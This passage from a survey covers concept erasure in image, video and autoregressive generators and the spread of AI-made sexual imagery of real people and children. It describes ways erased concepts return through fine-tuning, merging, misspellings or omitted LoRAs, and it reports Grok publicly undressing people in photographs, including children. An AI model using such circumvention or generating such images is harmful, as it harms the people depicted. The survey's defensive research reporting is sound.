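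The erasure method had the most effect on how much of a concept returned after further training. UCE was by far the most stable, although for unsafe content it had left 64.9% of images flagged even before that training, so there was little to bring back. After a LoRA produced no resurgence with UCE, the researchers trained all the weights in the second stage. They suspect that UCE is more stable because it maps the concept's name directly to something more general, such as "a person", whereas MACE relies on fine-tuning to suppress the name.

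With ESD, erasing through the cross-attention layers reduced resurgence, and changing all the weights reduced it only slightly more. Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence worse for ESD but not noticeably for the other six methods. Less training in the second stage didn't reliably prevent resurgence. Some of the ten celebrities that MACE had erased returned after a fiftieth of the usual second-stage training.

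A learned word vector still brought the concept back in most images after UCE, so UCE's stability doesn't mean the concept is gone. UCE probably leaves most of the model's ability to generate the concept intact and breaks the link from its name, which ordinary fine-tuning happens not to restore.

#### The explanation offered

Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model in which erasure sets the weights to zero along the concept's directions. If further training on new pictures changes the weights along directions that overlap with these, part of each update falls along the erased directions. For example, if the erased direction is (1, 0) and the new pictures move the weights along (0.6, 0.8), a step of length 1 moves them 0.6 along the erased direction.

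Their result puts a minimum on this pull:

pull into the erased directions ≥ 2√(1 − a) · √γ

Here 1 − a is the share of noise in the noisy image, and γ is the smallest squared overlap between any of the training directions and the erased ones. In the example γ = 0.6² = 0.36, so with a = 0.75 the minimum is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A second result guarantees that the weights then move by at least a certain amount, which is larger when the new pictures vary less along the erased directions, because the data then constrains the weights less. With a = 0.75, the guaranteed movement is four times as large when the variance is 0 as when it is 1.

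The researchers conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the directions overlap at all, but this bound doesn't prove this. If the new pictures also pull along (0.8, −0.6), the two training directions cover the whole plane, including (0, 1), which is at right angles to the erased direction. γ then falls to zero and the formula no longer guarantees any resurgence, even though the total overlap has grown. Real fine-tuning involves many directions, so the analysis is better read as a plausible mechanism than as a proof. The researchers also say that extending it to nonlinear models is an open problem.

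### Adding a LoRA or merging models

Suriyakumar and colleagues used LoRAs for the further training, except with UCE, so a LoRA trained on an erased model can undo the erasure by accident. Many shared LoRAs were instead made for the original model. Adding one of these to an edited matrix leaves the edit in place and adds a second change. An unrelated LoRA might therefore do little to undo the erasure, though the two changes can interact in later layers. A LoRA for the erased artist adds its own information about the style.

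Merging, in which users average the weights of two models to combine their strengths, weakens an erasure more directly. In the two-dimensional example used for UCE, the original matrix left the erased concept at (1, 0), and the successful edit sent it to (0, 1). Averaging the two matrices sends it to (0.5, 0.5), which restores half of the old output. In a whole network, the effect on the picture could be larger or smaller than half because the layers are nonlinear. Merging two models with the same edit would preserve it. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not test merging, so how often it restores a concept in practice is uncertain.

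### What fast relearning proves

Other studies trained erased models to recover the concept. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested this on ten objects. For models erased with ESD, the training raised recognition from 0.5% to between 47.0% and 76.7%, depending on the kind of training. For UCE, it raised recognition from 11.2% to between 48.8% and 58.3%. The unmodified model scored 74.9%. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, raised the average rate of detected nudity from 8.6% to 40.3% across six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX.1-dev.

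Quick recovery of an erased concept is weak evidence that erasure only suppressed it, though Liu and Zhang took it as a sign of this. A capable model also learns new concepts quickly, as Stable Diffusion did with the moongate and with Sprigatito, a Pokémon introduced after the model was trained. An erased model that relearns churches from pictures of churches may likewise be learning them as a new concept. The results of Tae and colleagues are even weaker evidence of what remained, because their training uses the original, unerased model as a teacher.

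Resurgence is stronger evidence that erased concepts remain in the weights. Pictures of ten celebrities contain no information about the faces of 100 others, so a model that had lost those faces could not have regained them by training on those pictures.

When the test is fine-tuning on the concept itself, the decisive control is a model that never learned it. Researchers could train two models from scratch on the same data, but leave every picture of the concept out of one model's training set. They would then erase the concept from the model that had learned it, fine-tune both on the same few pictures of the concept, and compare how much training each needs to reach the same recognition rate. If the erased model needs less, some of the concept survived. If both need the same amount, erasure worked as well as perfectly filtering the concept out of the training data.

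The comparison has to be made early in fine-tuning, because enough training hides the difference, as it nearly did with Creţu and colleagues' filtered models. A control that takes less compute is to teach an existing model a comparable concept that it lacks. This is less reliable because one concept may be easier to learn than another. For example, a cartoon character may be easier than a church.

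### Defences that anticipate further training

Even if a concept were completely removed, the model could learn it again from a few pictures. Some defences therefore try to make relearning difficult.

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, called this immunization. Glaze alters an artist's pictures, while IMMA alters the model before release so that its weights are a bad starting point for learning a chosen concept. They reported that it made it harder to imitate styles and learn inappropriate content with LoRA, textual inversion and DreamBooth. *GIFT* (2025) notes that IMMA simulates fine-tuning during immunization. It presents a method that also tries to preserve safe concepts, and reports better resistance than ESD or IMMA for objects, styles and unsafe content.

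Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, add a similar idea to existing erasure methods. During erasure, the software makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it on the forbidden concept, and measures how well the attempt went. It then changes the released weights so that such an attempt would go badly. For a small fine-tuning step of size τ, the added objective is approximately

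−L(forbidden) + τ‖g_f‖² + τζ(g_f · g_r)

L(forbidden) is the training loss on the forbidden concept, g_f is the gradient of that loss, g_r is the gradient of the loss on harmless related material, and ζ weights the last term. Minimising the middle term makes g_f small, so relearning starts slowly. Minimising the last term makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so learning the forbidden concept damages the related one. If g_f = (1, 0) and g_r = (−0.5, 0.8), a step of −0.1 × g_f lowers the forbidden loss by about 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.05. The aim is that retraining the model to draw nudity also makes it lose its ability to draw skin.

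The researchers applied this to ESD, SDD, UCE and RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on harmful pictures, harmless pictures, cartoon characters and artists' styles, all generated with FLUX.1. Their example images of characters and styles show models after 100 updates, a tenth of the training that Suriyakumar and colleagues used, so they give little evidence of what longer fine-tuning would do. ResAlign, another method built to survive later fine-tuning, had only small side effects in Komaei Koma and colleagues' comparison, so a method can resist relearning without badly damaging a model's other abilities.

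All these defences depend on guessing how someone will fine-tune the model, and that person chooses the pictures, captions and training method after the release. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) tests IMMA and a newer method, CLAMP, on Van Gogh and four of the artists from the ESD user study. It compares ordinary fine-tuning with variations such as a different source of pictures or different captions. Its conclusion, stated in the title, closely resembles what Hönig and colleagues found for altered pictures. As with Glaze, improvements to the defence don't reach copies people have already downloaded.

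## Erasure in transformer, few-step, autoregressive and video models, from 2024

Researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.x, as Ziv and Sharif (2026) point out in *Haste Makes Waste?*, a study of faster image generators. The broadest comparisons of side effects, by Moon, Wei, Komaei Koma and their colleagues, all used version 1.4 or 1.5. Work on erased concepts that return after unrelated training used version 1.4, with a check on 2.1. Researchers usually gave newer generators only a short extra test, as when Concept Score Relearning brought nudity back in erased copies of FLUX.1-dev. Developers have meanwhile changed the network, the text encoder and the number of denoising steps, and some models no longer start from noise.

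### Why the older methods do not carry over to FLUX

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX process text and image tokens as one sequence in shared attention blocks, so they have no cross-attention layer whose key and value matrices act only on the prompt. Direct edits such as UCE also need text vectors that stay the same throughout generation. In a shared block, the text tokens take in information from the image, so their vectors change from block to block and from step to step. The text vectors are fixed only before the first block, and versions of UCE adapted to these models edit the projection there.

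The text encoder also differs. Both models use T5, a language model trained only on text, which represents a word largely through its sentence. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared T5's vector for "nude" with those of more than 30,000 other vocabulary entries, and the closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Methods that choose anchors or neighbours by word similarity therefore choose poorly. Blocking particular words doesn't work well either. When the researchers set FLUX's attention to a brand's name to zero, the brand disappeared, but a misspelling of the name brought it back. T5's output is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which makes adversarial training much slower.

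The last difference, in what the network predicts, matters least. These models mix a clean image and noise in a straight line, and the network predicts the velocity v, which is the difference between the two ends of the line:

x = (1 − σ) · image + σ · noise, v = noise − image

Here σ is the share of noise. Rearranging gives v = (noise − x) / (1 − σ), so two velocity predictions for the same x differ in the same direction as the corresponding noise predictions. The ESD target, derived for noise, keeps its form:

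target = v(x) − η[v(x, c) − v(x)]

For example, if x = 0 and σ = 0.5, the noise predictions 0.2 and 0.8 become velocities of 0.4 and 1.6. With η = 1, the target velocity is −0.8, which corresponds to a noise prediction of −0.4, the same as ESD gave before.

### EraseAnything

EraseAnything, from 2025, was the first erasure method built for these models. It trains a LoRA on some of the text projections in FLUX's attention blocks. The training uses the velocity version of the ESD target and penalizes attention from other tokens to the concept's tokens. It also shuffles the words of each prompt so that the LoRA can't just learn the concept's position. Another loss keeps the velocity for unrelated concepts at its original value.

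A fourth loss is meant to make the attention features for "nude" resemble those for three unrelated concepts and differ from those for a synonym. GPT-4o picks the unrelated concepts, since T5's similarities can't. (Minimising the formula as printed would do the opposite, so the fraction in it is probably upside down.)

EraseAnything++ changes how training balances erasing and keeping. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasing loss and g_p the gradient of the loss that protects other concepts. The weights then move against

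g_e + λg_p, with λ = (−g_e · g_p − ε) / ‖g_p‖², or 0 if that is negative

where ε is the damage that training tolerates. Suppose g_e = (1, 2) and g_p = (−1, 0), so erasing makes the protected concepts worse. With ε = 0, λ is 1 and the update is (0, 2), which removes the conflict completely. With ε = 0.5 the update is (0.5, 2), and the protective loss rises at half the rate it otherwise would. To avoid computing both gradients, the software raises λ whenever the protective loss has just grown faster than ε allows.

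In October 2025, Jiang, Fan and colleagues reported in *Erased, But Not Forgotten* that erased FLUX models remained unsafe because someone with the weights could bring the concepts back. The table gives FLUX.1-dev results on their test, taken from the EraseAnything++ paper.

| Method | Exposed body parts on I2P | FID | UnlearnDiffAtk success | Success of the test by Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
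| Unmodified model | 605 | 21.32 | – | – |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 70.6% | 89.9% |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 78.0% | – |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 71.6% | 89.0% |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 68.8% | 86.2% |

The new balancing method improved only slightly on the original EraseAnything. MACE had a lower attack success rate in the last column, and ESD-x had a lower rate against Ring-A-Bell (11.0%, compared with 22.9%), although Fan and colleagues wrote that the new method had the lowest rates in every test.

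The advantage over older methods may partly reflect tuning. Ziv and Sharif searched for good settings when they adapted the older methods to FLUX.1-dev. On 1,000 explicit prompts, ESD reduced the share of images with detected nudity from 25.6% to 5.7%, compared with 8.2% for EraseAnything. UCE reduced it only to 21.1% but left image quality intact, whereas in the table it erased the most and did the most damage.

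### Erasure by reward

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of training targets. The model generates a group of images for one prompt, software scores each image, and training makes the images that scored above the group's average more likely. For nudity, the score combines a detector's result with the image's CLIP similarity to a version of the prompt without the nudity. For objects and styles, the score is the CLIP similarity alone.

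A model trained only on this reward got worse at generating other things. Some batches therefore use unrelated prompts and a different reward, which favours images that fit the prompt and stay close to a reference image. The share of these batches rises when erasure is going well and falls when it gets worse.

On FLUX.1 Schnell, the reported rate of nudity was 8.8%, compared with 69.6% for ESD and 59.8% for EraseAnything. In the object tests, the erased object appeared in 0.8% of attempts. The other objects appeared in 98.1%, compared with 55.4% after ESD. The CLIP score on ordinary captions rose from 31.33 to 32.57, but the training rewarded CLIP similarity directly, so the increase isn't independent evidence of better images.

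### Few-step models

FLUX.1 Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo generate an image in one to four steps. Developers make such models by distillation, training a student model to reproduce in a few large steps what a slower teacher does in many. Ziv and Sharif compared two students with their teachers. One student was Turbo, and the other was a model they distilled from FLUX.1-dev by a lighter method called SCFM. The table gives the share of images with detected nudity for the same 1,000 prompts. DICE is Ziv and Sharif's own method.

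| Model | Steps | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 24.3% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 18.5% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo (student) | 4 | 32.3% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 22.5% | 3.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev (teacher) | 50 | 25.6% | 5.7% | 8.2% | 21.1% | – |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 32.8% | 8.4% | 16.3% | 27.8% | 5.3% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell (teacher undisclosed) | 4 | 23.5% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 18.2% | 4.6% |

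Both students produced more nudity than their teachers, and they still did after each of the existing methods had been applied to both.

The researchers traced part of the problem to classifier-free guidance. Students such as Turbo and Schnell do not apply guidance during generation, because distillation builds it into their weights. If v* is the teacher's prediction and ω the guidance scale used in distillation, the student's prediction with a prompt is approximately

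v(x, c) ≈ v*(x) + ω[v*(x, c) − v*(x)]

ESD moves away from the difference v(x, c) − v(x). If the student's prediction without a prompt still equalled the teacher's, this difference would be ω times the teacher's, which is too long but points the right way. Distillation never trains that prediction directly, however, and it drifts as the shared weights change. Calling the drift d, the student's difference becomes

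v(x, c) − v(x) ≈ ω[v*(x, c) − v*(x)] − d

Suppose the teacher's difference is (0.1, 0), ω is 4 and d is (0.3, −0.3). The student's difference is then (0.1, 0.3), which is about three times as long as the teacher's and points mostly in an unrelated direction. Erasure that follows the student's difference mostly changes something other than the concept.

The measurements fit this account. The cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's differences was 0.30 for Turbo and 0.64 for the lightly distilled SCFM model. It was only 0.07 for Schnell, but Schnell was compared with FLUX.1-dev, which may not be its teacher. Raising the guidance scale of FLUX.1-dev from 1 to 3.5 made the difference 3.6 times as long but hardly brought its direction closer to Schnell's. Guidance therefore explains the length better than the change of direction, and Ziv and Sharif don't claim a complete causal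 explanation. They also found that the same small change to the weights altered Turbo's predictions about twice as much as its teacher's, so any edit is more likely to have unintended effects.

DICE keeps the ESD target but trains on different latents. ESD normally uses latents from the model's own generation steps, and in a few-step model these are mostly very noisy, where the distortion is worst. DICE instead generates a finished image with the unedited student, mixes in a random amount of noise, and trains on the result. It also uses EraseAnything's attention penalty and keeps the predictions close to the unedited student's.

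DICE nearly eliminated detected nudity with little loss of image quality, but the older Stable Diffusion safety checker still flagged 43.1% of Turbo's images and 26.9% of Schnell's. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 27% to 50% of attempts, depending on the model. Adding a LoRA trained to erase the concept from the teacher also worked better on the students than applying EraseAnything directly, but this requires access to the teacher.

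### Models that generate images token by token

An autoregressive image generator works like a language model, predicting visual tokens one after another from the prompt and the tokens so far. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary and represents a small piece of the picture. The model gives every possible next token a score, which a softmax turns into a probability, and has no noise prediction to steer.

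EAR, an earlier method, had already applied ESD's idea to these scores, and VARE had covered models that build a picture from coarse to fine. Obliviate, which Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) introduced in *OBLIVIATE*, computes target scores from a frozen copy of the model:

target scores = z(x) − η[z(x, c) − z(x)]

Here x is the sequence of image tokens so far, and z gives the scores for the next token with or without the prompt c. Suppose the vocabulary contains only a red token and a green one, and both score 1 without a prompt. With the prompt "Coca-Cola logo", red scores 3 and green still scores 1, so red has a probability of 88%. With η = 1, the target score for red is 1 − (3 − 1) = −1, and its probability falls to 12%.

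Both predictions must continue the same partial picture. EAR compared the prompted picture with a separately generated unprompted one, so the difference between the scores reflected everything that differed between the pictures. Obliviate generates one picture with the target prompt and computes both sets of scores on it. It then trains on all the tokens at once, matching the whole probability distribution at each position instead of a single best token, because many visual tokens look nearly alike. On the Liquid model, training on single tokens gave an FID of 23.24, compared with 15.41 for whole distributions.

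The table shows how often detectors found the concept before and after erasure.

| Model | Nudity, ordinary risky prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Gore | Coca-Cola branding | FID, nudity erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 45.8% → 3.7% | 91.6% → 3.2% | 87.7% → 39.1% | 94.6% → 5.2% | 14.24 → 15.41 |
| Emu3-Gen | 45.9% → 5.0% | 82.1% → 11.6% | 86.9% → 56.8% | 98.7% → 4.1% | 12.14 → 15.33 |
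| Janus-Pro | 62.1% → 18.1% | 55.8% → 1.1% | 94.7% → 77.8% | 87.8% → 0.2% | 12.39 → 12.31 |

Obliviate removed the logo almost completely but left much of the gore. On Janus-Pro, EAR reduced nudity on Ring-A-Bell to 11.6% but raised FID to 31.63. Obliviate has a similar trade-off at higher strengths. On Emu3-Gen, raising η from 1 to 2 cut the nudity rate on Ring-A-Bell to 5.3% but raised FID to 25.62.

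When one or two object classes were erased from Janus-Pro, the detector found none of the erased objects, but when five were erased, it found them in 47.6% of images on average. Erasing five classes also lowered the model's score for combining objects and attributes from 79.4 to about 75. Shakibania and colleagues did not test attacks designed against the edited models, so the low Ring-A-Bell figures show resistance only to prompts written in advance.

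### Video

Erasure in a video generator has to keep a concept out of every frame without degrading the movement. VideoEraser, an early method, adjusts the prompt's representation and the guidance while the model runs. When Fan and colleagues tested it on Open-Sora, the share of clips with real motion fell from 57.6% to 19.4%. VideoEraser still got the best smoothness score, because nearly identical frames count as smooth.

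EraseAnything++ applies its image losses to the first frame, then extends them over the whole clip. It kept motion in 55.8% of clips and reduced the nudity rate on detailed prompts from 58.6% to 17.3%, compared with 21.5% for VideoEraser. Of the clips that began without nudity, 7.2% showed it later, compared with 23.6% without the training on later frames.

An average over all frames can hide such lapses. If a parachute appears in two frames of an 81-frame clip, the average is only 2.5%, although a viewer may well notice it. In *FADE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured the gap between the worst frame and the average. Their method starts with an edit like UCE's, then adds a LoRA for each concept and varies its strength by frame and denoising step. When they applied the LoRAs equally to every frame, the average hardly changed, but the gap rose from 2.7 to 8.5 points.

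One method erased 16 concepts from a single Wan2.1 model using LoRAs and a router that switches on only those relevant to the prompt. In the object tests, a classifier found the erased object in 4.9% of frames on average, compared with 77.8% before erasure and 15.5% with VideoEraser. Nudity still appeared in 19% of frames, down from 84%. Much of the precision depends on the router. A single LoRA trained on all 16 concepts erased more but ruined the videos. As with SPM, anyone with a copy of the model can leave out the router and the LoRAs.

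Li and colleagues also applied erasure methods designed for image models to the video model Wan2.1. Objects that should have been erased still appeared in 71.6% of frames with UCE and 54.0% with MACE. Wan2.1 has separate cross-attention layers, so the lack of such layers can't be the only reason that older methods fail on newer models.

Results for the same video erasure method vary widely between studies. T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the model's weights, left the erased object recognisable in 7.6% of frames in tests on Open-Sora and 65.7% in tests on Wan2.1. The Open-Sora tests erased one object at a time, while the Wan2.1 tests erased all the objects from one model, which probably explains part of the gap.

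## Real people and child abuse imagery in open models, 2023 to 2026

MACE erased celebrities almost completely by the usual measure, but every prompt in that kind of test names the person. Anyone with a few photographs of someone can generate their likeness without using the name. This matters most for sexual images of real adults and for images of child sexual abuse, where the harm is most serious and the law most limits the tests researchers can run.

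### Why removing a name leaves the likeness

Fine-tuning on a few photographs can teach a model someone's face again, however the developer suppressed that person's name. Creţu and colleagues found that this worked as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones.

Editing models need no further training to depict a particular person, because the user supplies a photograph along with the instruction. The weights need not contain anything about that person, so the developer has nothing to erase. The developer can still remove the model's ability to depict nudity, which would help against sexual images but not against a fake picture of a politician being arrested, because that picture combines a face with ordinary concepts.

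People can also alter their photographs before posting them, but, as with artists' pictures, they can't update the protection on copies that others have already saved.

### Public figures on hosted services

Companies that run a model on their own servers can set rules about whom it depicts, and OpenAI has loosened its rules over time. DALL·E 3, released in 2023, declined requests that named a public figure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) announced that ChatGPT's built-in image generator would no longer block images of adults just because they were public figures. It would apply the same restrictions to these images as to uploaded photographs of people. It would still try to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors, and public figures could opt out.

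Later that year OpenAI set a stricter rule for its video app Sora, requiring living people to consent before others could use their likeness. Historical figures had no such protection at first, and the company paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected.

These rules depend on filters that make mistakes. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its policies, which cover much more than real people. The model produced such an image 685 times (22% of attempts), and the filters caught 658 of them (96.1%), so 27 (0.9% of attempts) got through. When the model reasoned before drawing, it produced such images in only 6.7% of attempts, but the filters caught only 87.5% of them, so the proportion of attempts that got through was almost the same, at 0.8%. For Images 2.5, OpenAI moved from matching outputs against a list of banned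 categories towards judging the harm they would do in real use, which makes the two versions hard to compare.

### The Grok affair

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Some of the photographs showed children. Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised. It didn't examine the prompts, so the estimate doesn't show how many images were altered photographs of real people.

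On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies. Five days later it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing for any user. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised pictures from Grok in later tests. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations in January.

Grok was a hosted service, so one company could change within days what every user got. The company had released the feature without adequate safeguards and acted only after a public outcry.

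### Models of real people on sharing sites

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the public descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, the two main sites for sharing them. It counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to imitate identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. The people imitated ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of the models targeted women.

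The researchers could not see what people did with the files. Many descriptions indicated an intention to make sexual images, but the download counts include repeat downloads and downloads by people who were curious or making harmless fan art. However, the counts leave out models that people made but never shared.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face said, when asked about this, that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and it invited people to report any. It did not say whether it was searching for such models itself.

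A ban on one site therefore moved part of the collection to another. It probably still had some effect, since over 5,000 files is well short of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, and a file that is harder to find will reach fewer people. Payment companies brought about the ban, which suggests they influence such sites more than the sites' own rules do.

### The AI Forensics audit

Hugging Face also runs small web apps for its users, called Spaces, that let visitors try a model in a browser without downloading anything. On 28 July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of the Spaces that edit images.

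The auditors identified the models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest in that category on 25 June. They gave each of the top nine the same picture, which was AI-generated so that no real person would be harmed, and one plainly worded request to undress the person in it. Seven complied. The auditors did not try to get around safeguards, so the other two might have complied if they had tried harder.

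They also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but generated nothing. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, these received more than 1,000 requests in seven days, 73% of them sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, 95% targeted women and 6.7% targeted a minor. About 50 of every 1,000 requests were therefore sexual and targeted a minor.

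These percentages are shares of requests, not people, and some visitors may have tried again when the Space returned nothing. Visitors to an unfamiliar image-editing app are also not typical of everyone who uses image generators. Still, the percentages show that the demand reaches even a new and obscure tool within a week.

Hugging Face's policies prohibit non-consensual sexual imagery, but only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking their output. Developers decide whether to add safeguards. AI Forensics recommended that Hugging Face filter requests and scan results across all Spaces. On 5 August it added a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images, and used it to find Spaces that could. In a letter dated 30 July on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the sender asked Hugging Face what review it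 applied before an image-editing Space became public.

The recommendation is reasonable because Hugging Face can inspect requests and pictures when a model runs in a Space, just as OpenAI does, but its last chance to intervene with a downloaded model is when it decides whether to offer the file.

### How much AI-made abuse imagery analysts find

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds and assesses child sexual abuse material so that it can be removed. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. Most of the 2026 images showed girls and children aged seven to 13.

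These figures cover still images only. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a higher total of 8,029 for 2025 because it includes videos, so comparing it with 6,310 would wrongly suggest a fall. The 8,029 total was 14% above the previous year's.

The counts include only what analysts found and confirmed, which depends on where they look and how much time they have. They are a lower limit on what exists, and part of any increase may come from better searching. They also don't show which generators people used, so they can't be used to judge whether a safeguard in a particular model worked.

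Report Remove, a service that helps young people get sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that an image had been faked or manipulated, more than the 397 it received in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software rather than AI.

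According to Bloomberg, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, but most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data collected for training and removed them. The total therefore doesn't measure how many abuse images were made with AI models.

### What developers and hosts promised

In April 2024 ten companies signed Safety by Design, a set of commitments led by Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (OpenAI, 2024). They agreed to remove child abuse material from training data and report it, to release models only after evaluating them for child safety, to keep fighting such material on their platforms after release, and to publish progress updates every year.

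The commitments are voluntary, and Hugging Face is not on that list. They also best suit a developer that keeps control of its model. Removing abuse material from the training data and evaluating the resulting model are useful before any release, but a company can no longer maintain the copies once it has published the weights.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how hard it is to withdraw a model. In December 2023, the Stanford researchers who found abuse images in LAION-5B recommended that hosts stop distributing versions of the model that lacked safety measures. Runway, which had released the model, removed its official copy from Hugging Face in August 2024. By then other users had copies, and some had posted them.

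### Detecting abuse images, including new ones

Platforms have long used hash matching to recognise known abuse material, but it misses newly generated images because their hashes aren't on any list. In September 2025 OpenAI said it therefore also used a classifier from Thorn, which can flag new images based on what they show.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material, developed with help from NCMEC and free to organisations OpenAI has vetted (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). The classifier separately flags whether an image may be AI-generated, which could help investigators who need to know whether there is a real child to find. OpenAI requires people to review the flags and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, won't give access to individual developers without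 special training.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the test results. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images. It added that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this is the same result in another form. If the old tool flagged 100 images and the new one flags 52 with the same number of abusive ones among them, the proportion rises by a factor of 100/52, or 1.9. (UA.News describes the 48% as a fall in false flags, which is a different measure.)

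At fal, a company that hosts image models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. That share depends on how common abuse material is among fal's uploads, as well as on the classifier. For example, if one in 100 of a million uploads were abusive, a classifier that flags 90% of abusive images and 0.1% of harmless ones would make 9,000 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. If only one in 10,000 were abusive, it would make 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% would be correct.

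Outsiders have rarely been able to check such figures. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained that developers of child-safety classifiers publish almost nothing about how well they work or where they fail, and that organisations give up on the tools as a result. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with its classifier partly addresses this complaint, with sections on demographic performance and known limitations. The numbers are still the company's own, since few others may lawfully hold the images needed to check them.

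Like Stable Diffusion's safety checker, a classifier protects only a service that chooses to run it. It can catch images made on a private computer only when somebody uploads them.

### Testing a model that nobody may prompt

Prompting a model to test whether it can generate child abuse imagery could itself be a crime, and US federal law has no general exemption for researchers. Creţu and colleagues used images of children wearing glasses as a substitute, and AI Forensics recorded requests without fulfilling them. Nobody has published attack success rates for abuse imagery like those for nudity or Van Gogh's style, and claims that a model can't produce it rest on indirect evidence.

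One alternative is to inspect a model without generating images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a framework for detecting whether someone has fine-tuned a diffusion model on inappropriate images. Investigators are not allowed to generate anything from the suspicious model, and they can't rely on its prompts because its maker may have disguised them. The framework combines analysis of text embeddings, classification of the model's denoising trajectories, inspection of its parameters, and an encoding of the network. The researchers call it promising but leave controlled experiments to future work.

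Such an audit could help a host screen thousands of uploaded files. A clean result would not rule out that a model can produce abuse imagery, though, because models can combine concepts they learned separately from lawful pictures.

Leaving the latents undecoded may not remove the legal risk either. The US definition of a visual depiction includes stored data that can be converted into an image, which arguably covers a latent near the end of denoising. Inspecting only the weights avoids this problem.

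In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), to test whether models can produce child abuse imagery. It also planned to have experts design safeguards for the testers and the material. Authorised testing would provide the missing direct evidence of what models can produce, and developers could test before release, while they can still change the model.

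### The law on images, models and hosts

The main US law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made images. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

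The Act covers pictures and videos, so its wording would require a site to take down a fake nude but not the model that made it. It also depends on the victim finding the image, and it doesn't punish someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private. Abuse imagery of children falls under separate and much stricter criminal laws.

Since February 2026 it has been an offence in the UK to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. According to The Free Press Journal, the government has also made it illegal to adapt a model to create child abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries a prison sentence of up to five years. The model offences can apply to a person who uploads a model even if nobody has found an image made with it.

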